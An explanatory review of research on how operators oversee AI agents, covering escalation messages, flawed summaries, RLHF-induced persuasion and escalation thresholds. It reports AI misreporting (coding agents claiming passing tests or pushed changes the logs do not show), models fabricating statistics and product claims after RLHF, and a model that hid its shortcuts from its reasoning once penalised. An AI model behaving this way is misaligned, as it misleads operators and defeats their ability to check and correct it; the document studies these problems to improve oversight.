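The checklist did best but took longest. However, each layout was tested on its own three tasks, so the errors shown with the checklist may have been easier to spot.

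Participants liked the full trace least, giving it an average rank of 3.00. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, they ranked it first. A company that chooses a format by asking operators which one they like may therefore not get the one they would trust for checking answers.

### Why a sensible process reassures people

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

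A sensible plan can still produce a wrong answer. To compare the prices of an aquarium pass and individual tickets, an agent should look up both, multiply the ticket price by the number of visits and subtract. An agent that guesses the child's price still follows these steps. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and that 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones come from a plan that looks sensible. Seeing a sensible plan should then raise someone's confidence in the answer only from 50% to about 53%, or 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8). The flowchart makes the plan prominent and hides how well the agent carried out each step, which may be why people caught the fewest errors with it.

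Removing the process, however, can take away context that people need to check the work. One participant found the context "very torn apart" in the checklist. Participants went back to the original trace eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. They needed the order of the steps because an early mistake can spoil everything that depends on it. The process can also reveal a missing step. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child.

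An escalation should therefore begin with the result and its weak points, and link each one to the step where it arose. For the aquarium, the agent might write:

> "Annual passes look cheaper for four visits, but I couldn't find the ticket price for a five-year-old, so I estimated it. I also assumed you live outside Washington State. Either could change the answer. Do you know the child's price, and do you live in Washington State? These links show where I looked and how I calculated the saving."

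Participants particularly wanted to know what the agent had looked for but not found. They also wanted to see alternatives, because a record of the agent's steps lets them check only those steps. For example, if the agent never opened the aquarium's official website, its screenshots of other sites may all support the same wrong price.

### A new interface that made people surer of wrong answers

For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace, so that clicking on a requirement opened the relevant step and screenshot. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown, and a red cross as contradicted by the evidence. The researchers wrote these labels by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick.

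Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes to judge each one.

The researchers compared the interfaces using *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary:

g = (average with the new interface − average with the original trace) / standard deviation × correction for small samples

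For example, when participants correctly identified a wrong answer, the average time fell from 271 to 230 seconds. Individual times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, so the 41-second difference is about two-thirds of a standard deviation. After the correction, the effect size is −0.65. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, regardless of sign.

| Measure | Original trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
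|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, wrong answers identified | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, wrong answers accepted (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence, right answers accepted (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

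The confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not have made people faster.

The published averages also imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface only because participants rejected none of the right answers, compared with two when they used the original trace.

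Participants' confidence also became a poorer guide to whether the answer they had accepted was right. With the original trace, they were noticeably surer when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one, but with the new interface they were about equally sure in both cases. This matters because an operator who feels doubtful can look again or ask a colleague. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. The evidence is limited, with only 11 accepted wrong answers per interface, but the result goes against the researchers' own design, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain it.

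### What programmers checked in "Looks Fine to Me"

Participants in the Magentic-UI studies mostly had to judge an agent's account of its work. Programmers can test the work itself, but this helps only if they choose the right test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious fault that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a *silent defect*, a fault that the supplied tests didn't detect, in the other two. The researchers told participants that these tests covered only basic functionality.

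Participants corrected 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. For 34 of the 43 defects they did not correct, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows how far their checks got.

| What the participant did | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked something related to the task's particular requirements | 40 |
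| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

They corrected two more defects in other ways. So most of the failures didn't come from a lack of checking. In one task, the program had to add up customers' charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example, or asking the agent to "check" its work, might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

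An agent could therefore tell the operator what its tests leave out and suggest a useful one: "The tests pass, but none of them includes a refund. Try a charge of $50 and a refund of $50. The total should be zero." Dissanayake and colleagues propose this kind of help but haven't tested it. The help also depends on the agent recognising the gap, and an agent that has misunderstood refunds may suggest the wrong test.

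Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Correcting a defect takes time, so this doesn't prove that spending longer leads to better checking. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence, but mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. A company could ask operators how thoroughly they checked, but it shouldn't use the answers to rank them against each other.

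A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious fault, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so the effect needs a larger test. Success also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their results. Their checks were better aimed but no more frequent. Some participants had begun to suspect a trap, which an operator at work has less reason to do.

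### Larger studies of explanations and plans

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports similar overconfidence among 86 programmers. An *assertion* is a line of code that states a condition the program must satisfy. Participants correctly judged 74% of the correct AI-written assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with confidence of about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They took an average of 123 seconds to identify an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one.

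Plain-language explanations didn't improve participants' accuracy. People who saw an incomplete explanation were less accurate than those who saw an exact one, and more confident than those who saw none. An explanation that leaves out a condition may therefore be worse than no explanation. The two programming studies differ on whether expertise helps. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers did best, correcting 57% of silent defects, compared with 17% for beginners. Kaufman and colleagues found no link between experience and accuracy. The first result comes from only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, so a company shouldn't assume that experienced staff will catch an agent's errors.

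People also trust flawed plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Across the tasks and groups, 75% to 97% of participants trusted the good plans, but only 3% to 27% distrusted the flawed ones. Letting people edit the plan or supervise each step didn't make their trust more accurate, and their edits made good plans slightly worse on average.

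These figures may exaggerate the problem. One plan that the researchers classed as flawed still led to the right result 78% of the time when the agent carried it out alone, so trusting it was often reasonable. Supervision also helped with one task, a trip to Japan, where the agent often chose the wrong itinerary. People who could correct individual steps got the right result in 22% to 23% of cases, compared with 3% to 6% for the others. Operators may gain more from being able to correct the step that goes wrong than from reviewing the plan again.

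The evidence on showing an AI's reasoning is more mixed. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high-school graduates science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them. An AI had answered half of the problems wrongly. People who saw only the AI's answer accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. Adding an argument for the answer raised these figures to 74% and 58%. With arguments both for and against the answer, people accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones.

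Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the model's full reasoning had the same overall accuracy, 60%, accepting 75% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. People who saw the two-sided version accepted 47% of the wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference could be due to chance. Adding the best reason to refuse to an approval prompt is still easy and worth testing.

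Operators often know things that the agent doesn't, and reading the agent's reasoning can distract them from using that knowledge. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment in which people had relevant information that the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without its reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Shortening the reasoning would probably not avoid the problem. The agent could instead ask for the missing information before it makes a recommendation.

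### Measuring an escalation by the operator's decision

These experiments suggest a way to measure how good an escalation is. A company collects cases where it knows the right decision, writes two or more versions of the message for each case, and randomly assigns operators to a version. It then records whether they decide correctly, how long they take and how confident they are. Every version should cover the same cases, which avoids the weakness of the three-layout comparison.

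Experiments need to measure what people do, as well as their attitudes and the quality of the message. In a test of *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that links an AI's claims about research papers to the evidence, participants said they trusted the AI less, but their reliance on it didn't change significantly. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI monitors can identify the decisions a user should verify and find the evidence for them. This helps to determine what an escalation should contain, but the scores don't measure whether a person would then decide better.

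Sun and colleagues' benchmark does offer a good way to create cases. They change a program so that it no longer follows its documentation but still passes its existing tests, then write a new test to confirm that the behaviour has changed. A company could plant similar faults in copies of its agents' past work and mix the altered copies with unaltered ones.

The cases need to be moderately difficult, because very easy or very hard ones reveal little about which message is better. *ReTrace* (2025) compared three ways of displaying a model's reasoning, and participants got 89% to 94% of the answers right with every display, partly because the questions were easy. In *Looks Fine to Me*, only 1 of 12 participants resolved a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable.

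The company should count right and wrong proposals separately, because errors are much more common in these experiments than in most real work. The table compares two invented messages, with assumed error rates of 50% for proposals in the test and 2% for those in real work.

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals approved | 95% | 85% |
| Wrong proposals refused | 50% | 75% |
| Correct decisions in the test | 72.5% | 80% |
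| Correct decisions at work | 94.1% | 84.8% |
| Wrong approvals per 1,000 proposals at work | 10 | 5 |
| Needless refusals per 1,000 proposals at work | 49 | 147 |

Message B scores better in the test but leads to fewer correct decisions at work. It prevents 5 wrong approvals but causes 98 needless refusals, so it is worth using only if a wrong approval does about 20 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That may be true of deleting a database, but not of misfiling a document. The calculation should also include the time operators spend on each message.

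The table also assumes that people check equally well when errors are rare, which is doubtful. Testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, and they refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. But participants in a short experiment have little to lose, and some in *Looks Fine to Me* said they would have checked high-stakes work more carefully.

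Small samples are easier to fix. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of errors caught, a company would need about 170 wrong cases for each version of the message. The final Magentic-UI study had 24. The company would need more if each operator judged several cases, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

Making the tests realistic is harder. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises controlled studies of oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. Spending five minutes on somebody else's finished task is very different from the work of an operator who has forgotten what they asked for three hours ago and has two other agents waiting. A company could run a more realistic test by adding a few cases with known answers to operators' normal work, with their agreement and with the proposed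 actions disabled. If errors were kept rare, results would come in slowly, so the company could first discard weak messages in quicker laboratory tests and try only the best two in the workplace.

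## Summaries that leave things out or persuade

A programmer who doubts an agent's code can run it, but many operators have only the AI's own account of what happened. That account can mislead them by leaving out an important fact, even if every sentence is true. It can also be more convincing than it should be, because developers often use people's approval to train models.

### Emergency-department notes written by a language model

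When an emergency department admits a patient, its doctors write a handoff note for the ward. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built to draft these notes at a New York hospital, using the records of 1,600 patients. Ordinary code copied in the test results, vital signs and medications. Llama 2, an early open model, wrote the patient's history, the possible diagnoses and the plan.

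Three emergency doctors then rated two notes for each of 50 patients, one written by the model and one by the patient's own doctors. They rated quality from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (excellent) and safety from 1 (life-threatening risk) to 5 (no identified risk). They judged usefulness assuming a doctor would edit the draft, but safety as if the note went to the ward unedited. A note with a gap can score well for usefulness and badly for safety, because it saves time if a doctor fills the gap but may harm the patient if nobody does.

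| What the doctors rated | Model's notes | Doctors' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Readability | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| Usefulness as a draft | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Safety of what was missing | 4.20 | 4.50 |
| Safety of the reasoning | 4.60 | 4.94 |
| Overall safety, unedited | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The model's notes were only slightly less complete, but their gaps were more dangerous. In 13 of 150 ratings (8.7%), a doctor scored the risk from missing information at 2, one step from life-threatening. No rating of the doctors' own notes was that low. Since three people rated each note, the 13 ratings could come from as few as five notes. Invented facts were a smaller problem, lowering the safety score in only five ratings, and only to 4.

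Some of the gaps may have arisen before the model wrote anything. Llama 2 could read only a few thousand words at a time, so another program first chose which sentences to give it. An agent on a long task has a similar weakness if it writes its report from a shortened history of its own work.

The three doctors preferred their colleagues' notes even though they had helped to design the system, so a bias in its favour can't explain their preference. But they could probably tell from the style which notes the model had written, and that may have influenced them. The study didn't follow what happened on the ward, so its safety scores are expert predictions of harm.

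### Why text-overlap scores rose while safety ratings fell

Automatic scores gave the opposite result. ROUGE-2 measures how many pairs of neighbouring words a summary shares with a reference text. The model's notes scored 0.322 and the doctors' notes 0.088. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

score = word pairs found in both texts / word pairs in the reference

Suppose the reference is "stop warfarin tonight and repeat the scan tomorrow", which has seven pairs of adjacent words. A summary that reads "continue warfarin tonight and repeat the scan tomorrow" shares six of them and scores 86%, although following it could cause a serious bleed. "Hold anticoagulant, rescan in the morning" gives the right instructions but scores zero.

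The model also had an advantage in style, because the research team had trained it on 1,500 notes edited in the same way as the reference texts. Hartman and colleagues also used SCALE, a score that estimates how well the patient's records support the summary, and the model again scored higher than the doctors, by 0.691 to 0.456. The doctors lost points for using shortcuts and jargon. They also lost points for adding things they knew that were not in the records, though on a ward that extra knowledge may be the most valuable part of the note.

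None of these scores gives extra weight to a missing allergy. A summary can therefore repeat dozens of minor facts accurately, omit the one that would change the treatment, and still score well.

Llama 2 is far behind current models, so the 8.7% is a poor guide to how often current models leave out something dangerous. Newer evaluations still need to separate accuracy from importance. *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* (Conway, Hada and colleagues, 2026) compares language models on a narrower task, turning what nurses say in invented handovers into structured information. This kind of test can show whether a model captured what the nurse said, but not whether the nurse mentioned everything the next shift needed.

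### Coding agents' reports compared with their logs

Coding agents are easier to study because software records every action they take. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared the agent's stated plan, action log and final report across 5,851 sessions in which developers used agents on their own projects.

To measure omission, they matched each claim in the report to at most one action in the log. On average, 90.6% of the actions had no matching claim. They also gave another model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists scored an average of 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the log.

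These figures are less alarming than they sound because they mostly reflect how short the reports are. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. Even a report that correctly described four actions would leave out 93% of them and score only about 0.13 on the other measure. Few operators would want a report that listed all 59.

Which actions the report leaves out matters more. The logs contained 1,148 commands of kinds that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a folder and its contents. That is one action in 310, or about one for every five sessions. Ordinary code could add every such command to the report without making it much longer.

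Some reports also contained claims that the log didn't support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support for only 36. They drew these from the claims that simple matching rules couldn't classify, so reports as a whole are probably more reliable than this. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched through the test files. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared server, but the log contained no command to do so. These may have been mistakes rather than deception, but an operator who reads "all tests pass" is misled either way.

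The researchers had first used a language model to check the claims. It judged 67% of the same sample to be supported, almost twice as many as the hand check did, and most of its mistakes favoured the agent. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from its verdicts. A company that uses one model to check another's reports should first compare a sample of the checking model's verdicts with a person's.

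### Reports that drift back to the plan

Agents abandoned about 28% of the steps they had planned. Abandoning a step is often sensible, since an agent learns more about a problem as it works. But the operator may have approved the plan, and needs to know where the agent departed from it.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured whether a report was closer to the plan or to the log:

repair index = share of the report that fits the plan − share of the report that fits the log

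A reported action fits the plan or the log if it appears there in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it twice and stops, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported actions fit the plan, but only the edit fits the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Across 2,327 sessions, the median index was exactly zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports usually followed the log when agents did what they had planned, and tended to resemble the abandoned plan when agents had done something quite different.

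The measure is coarse. It sorts actions into six broad types, so it can't distinguish an edit to the right file from an edit to the wrong one, and a score based on four claims can take only a few values. It also doesn't explain the drift, which may occur because the model uses the plan as an outline for its summary. Most of the sessions came from a single product, Claude Code, and all involved programming.

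An operator can't use a report's lack of detail as a warning sign, because reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the log in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code than in other sessions. It would be safer to have software compare the plan with the log after every task and list the steps the agent skipped or added.

### How rewarding approval can teach a model to persuade

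Omission may be a side effect of writing briefly. Persuasion can come from training, and in particular from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to make models more helpful. It works roughly as follows:

1. People rate the model's answers or choose between two of them, usually in a limited time.
2. Developers train a *reward model* to predict these judgements, because asking people about every answer would cost too much.
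3. The language model writes many answers, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that the reward model scores highly.
4. If people overlook certain errors or trust a confident tone, the reward model learns the same weakness.
5. The language model can then raise its score by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Training favours whichever is easier.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and people approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 65%. If it becomes right 60% of the time, approval rises to 70%. If it instead stays right half the time but makes its wrong answers so plausible that people approve 60% of them, approval rises to 75%. The second change earns more reward although it helps nobody, and it can happen without the model intending to deceive.

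In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judged a model's work before and after RLHF. Readers had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long story, and programming students had ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, people approved more of the model's work, but the work was hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The share of incorrect programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

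After training, the models were better at defending their mistakes. They invented convincing statistics, quoted selectively from the story and stopped contradicting themselves. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests people tended to write.

This result is weaker than it appears. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The language model often couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it because it hadn't seen the stories at all. Sounding plausible was therefore almost the only way to score well.

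When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the tests with people. The original study's first author defended withholding the story because the human judges in earlier work hadn't seen all of it either. But those judges had other help that the reward model lacked.

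Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that rewarding approval can encourage a model to mislead. Their criticism makes the original experiment a poor guide to ordinary training, but judging an argument without the story it describes is similar to being an operator who sees only the agent's account. A company that trains its agent on such an operator's approvals should therefore expect less honest results than one whose operators check the underlying records.

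When the stories were cut short again in a test with the newer model, the model learned very little, but its accuracy didn't fall. So a model doesn't always learn to mislead when information is missing, but it does lose much of the benefit of training.

### Claims about what the model doesn't know

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later found a large effect in a simulated shop where assistants helped people choose products. The customer could see only the price, while the assistant had some or all of the product's details. The researchers compared models before and after RLHF aimed at customers' immediate satisfaction.

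| What the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The biggest change came where the assistant had no information. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to get the model's estimate of how likely each claim was. These estimates hadn't worsened to the same extent, so the model seems to have become less committed to reporting them accurately rather than more confused.

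Liang and colleagues also describe *paltering*, using true statements to mislead. In their example, an assistant mentions an investment fund's "strong returns" but omits its high risks. Checking each sentence against the evidence wouldn't catch the omission.

The percentages don't apply to current agents, because these were small models from 2023 and 2024, trained on a narrow goal, and a language model judged their answers. But an operator who can't see the database is in much the same position as a customer who can see only the price, and may also be happiest with an answer that turns out to be false.

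Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that current models were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, mainly because the models supplied more information faster.

### When a penalty removes the admission

An obvious response is to penalise a model whenever it writes something that reveals bad behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google learned by accident what effect this can have. A penalty for taking shortcuts, which here means getting a good score without properly doing the task, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

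Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, also reports that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26%. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

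If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number taken silently rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

This was one small run, and Google didn't use it for any released model. Written reasoning also differs from a report to an operator. Still, a company could create the same pressure without noticing. If operators give low ratings to reports that admit a skipped test, and the company trains on those ratings, the agent may learn to keep skipping the test without reporting it.

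### Changing what the operator sees

One remedy is to link every claim to the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend treating actions and outcomes differently. "I edited the file" should link to the edit, while "the bug is fixed" should link to the test that confirmed it. If the log contains no such test, the software can mark the claim as unverified.

Links make false claims easier to catch, but they don't reveal facts that the report leaves out. An agent can also use evidence selectively, as the models in the story experiment did. A link can reassure people who never open it, much as the green ticks in the Magentic-UI study may have done. Ordinary code should therefore create the links where it can, and unverified claims should stand out more than verified ones.

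Another remedy is to require a line stating what the agent doesn't know or didn't do. Agents seldom volunteer this, and only about 5% of the claims in the coding reports concerned something the agent had not done. Agents would probably fill in a required field, as the blocked coding agents did on their tickets, but the answer may be useless. An agent could write "I did not test every possible case" on every report, and operators would soon stop reading the line. An agent also can't list a problem it hasn't noticed. The line works best for things that software can confirm, such as "I did not run the checkout tests".

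The agent could also give the strongest case against its own recommendation. The experiment with science and maths problems gave weak evidence that this helps people reject wrong answers. But the agent has already chosen a side, so it may write a weak objection that makes its recommendation look better. A very persuasive objection could also lead the operator to reject a good recommendation. The agent should base the objection on a specific fact and explain what would settle the matter.

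A second model could write its own summary. It must work from the log, because the first summary may already omit the important fact. Suppose each model misses a decisive fact 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. That rises to 10% if they share blind spots and the second model misses half of what the first one missed. The operator also has twice as much to read, unless the software shows only the points on which the summaries differ.

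Suppose an agent has changed how a shop rounds refunds and wants to release the new version. A persuasive but incomplete message might read:

> "The refund fix is complete and all tests pass. Ready to release?"

A better one would use several of these remedies:

> "I changed how refunds are rounded. All 14 refund tests passed at 14:02 (see log). I did not run the 60 checkout tests I had planned, because the test database was down. The best reason not to release now is that checkout uses the same rounding code, so customers could be charged the wrong amount. The database should be back tomorrow morning. I suggest waiting until I have run the checkout tests."

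"All tests pass" was true of the tests the agent ran. The longer message includes the one fact that should change the operator's answer and mentions the part of the plan the agent dropped.

### Rewarding honest reports separately

Better formats don't change the agent's incentives. OpenAI has tried to change them through training. After its main answer, the model writes a *confession*, an account of anything it did wrong, and receives a separate reward based only on how honest that account is. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI researchers compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that rewards the model for turning itself in and lets it keep its original reward.

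Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a task if it hides a skipped test and 0.6 if it admits skipping it. If that is its only score, the agent loses 0.4 points by being honest. Scoring its confession separately lets it keep the 1 point and earn another for the admission, so it has no reason to hide anything in the confession. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the OpenAI models rarely failed to confess misbehaviour.

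One objection to confessions is that the agent still benefits from the bad behaviour. Confessions help people find a problem, but developers must then fix the task or its scoring. If they instead deduct points for what the agent confesses, they recreate the pressure that made the Gemini model stop mentioning such behaviour. Whoever scores a confession also needs a way to tell whether it is complete, which is hardest for omissions. Confessions can't reveal mistakes the model hasn't recognised.

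*Split Personality Training* raises a more technical objection to confession training, which changes the same model that does the work and so could in theory make the work worse. The paper instead puts the honest reviewer in a small set of additional weights that developers switch on only after the task is finished, so training the reviewer can't change how the model does the task.

A model could also learn to confess to everything. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) guards against this with training data built from 385 school-level questions, each with one right and one wrong answer from the assistant. The user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. Since half the answers are right, always admitting a mistake would be wrong half the time. *Split Personality Training* reports that this simple exercise also made models more willing to admit hidden objectives in adversarial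 tests. However, admitting to a wrong date in history is much easier than noticing what a report on a four-hour task leaves out.

### Testing for the missing fact

A company can test any of these remedies on finished tasks. Someone who knows the work reads the full log, without seeing the agent's report, and lists the facts that would change the operator's decision. The company then counts how many of those facts each version of the report includes. A report that includes nine minor facts but omits the only decisive one should score zero, even though it covers 90% of the facts.

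The reviewer should also rate how much harm each omission could do, as the emergency doctors did. The reviewer should assume that the operator will check nothing else. Some tasks should have no decisive fact, so that the company can identify agents that add an alarming caveat to every report. The company can then give the reports to operators and record what they decide, because a fact in the last line of a long message may not help anyone.

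## Training models to judge when to ask and what to ask

Honest reports help the operator only if the agent stops to send them. Developers can write rules about when to stop, but an agent meets many situations that no rule covers. The model then has to judge whether a question is worth the operator's time. Researchers have begun to measure and train this judgement.

### When asking costs less than acting

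DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, treat escalation as a comparison of two costs. Let p be the chance that the agent's decision is right, C the cost of a wrong action, and c the cost of an escalation, which is mainly the operator's time. A right action costs nothing, so:

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C

expected cost of escalating = c

The agent should escalate when c is less than (1 − p) × C. Dividing both sides by C and rearranging gives the rule:

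escalate when p < 1 − c/C

Suppose a wrong refund costs a shop $40 and a question costs $10 of an employee's time. A mistake then costs four times as much as a question, so the agent should ask if it is less than 75% likely to be right. At 70%, acting would cost $12 on average, compared with $10 for asking. If a mistake cost 50 times as much as a question, the threshold would be 98%.

This is a simpler version of Horvitz's calculation, with one threshold instead of two because the agent can't choose to do nothing.

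The rule works only if the agent estimates p correctly. An agent overconfident by ten percentage points estimates 75% when its real chance is 65%. Acting then costs the shop $14 on average instead of $10. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a consistent bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it further.

### Eight models' thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested when eight models would escalate, using four kinds of decision from real records. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

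Each case stated how accurately a simple statistical rule predicted such cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers compared cases with different stated accuracies to estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. The last column of the table follows from the formula. For example, a threshold of 75% makes sense only if a mistake is four times as bad as a question.

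| Model | Threshold | Implied cost of a mistake, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | No finite value |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite value |

The thresholds above 100% come from fitting a straight line to each model's results. For these two models, the line stays above 50% escalation even at perfect accuracy.

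The models weren't told how serious a mistake would be, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaces one model with another may change the balance between mistakes and interruptions without noticing. A model's size and family don't predict its threshold, as the 38-point difference between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini shows.

The models also misjudged their own accuracy. The researchers removed the accuracy statement and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it then escalated. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80% for every model.

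An accurate average can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low for some loans and 27 points too high for some Wikipedia comments. The method measures confidence only indirectly, since a model might escalate more or less without the statement for other reasons.

### Stating the costs, reasoning and fine-tuning

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that a wrong answer is four times as bad as an escalation. The table shows how often two models then made the choice that matched the rule.

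| What the model had | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy statement only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs as well | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B needed both. Reasoning alone improved its predictions but made it escalate less, so it acted in cases where it should have asked. The tests with more reasoning used 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so their results are less precise.

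DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then *fine-tuned* Qwen3.5-9B, meaning they trained it further on worked examples. Each example showed how to take the accuracy from the statement, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. At 80% accuracy and a ratio of 4, the result is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is below 1, so the model should act. After this training, the model chose correctly in nearly every test, with cost ratios from 2 to 50 and on the film data, which it had not seen in training.

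The prompt told the model its own accuracy, so that score measures only the remaining step, which a line of ordinary code could have done. When the prompt left the accuracy out, the score fell to about 84%. The model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly.

Even the 84% figure overstates the model's ability. When a mistake is treated as 50 times as bad as a question, the threshold is 98%, so any estimate in that range leads the model to escalate. When a mistake is twice as bad, the threshold is 50%, and any such estimate leads it to act. The estimate affects the decision when a mistake is four times as bad and the threshold is 75%. There the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice, because it had learned how to use p without learning how to estimate it.

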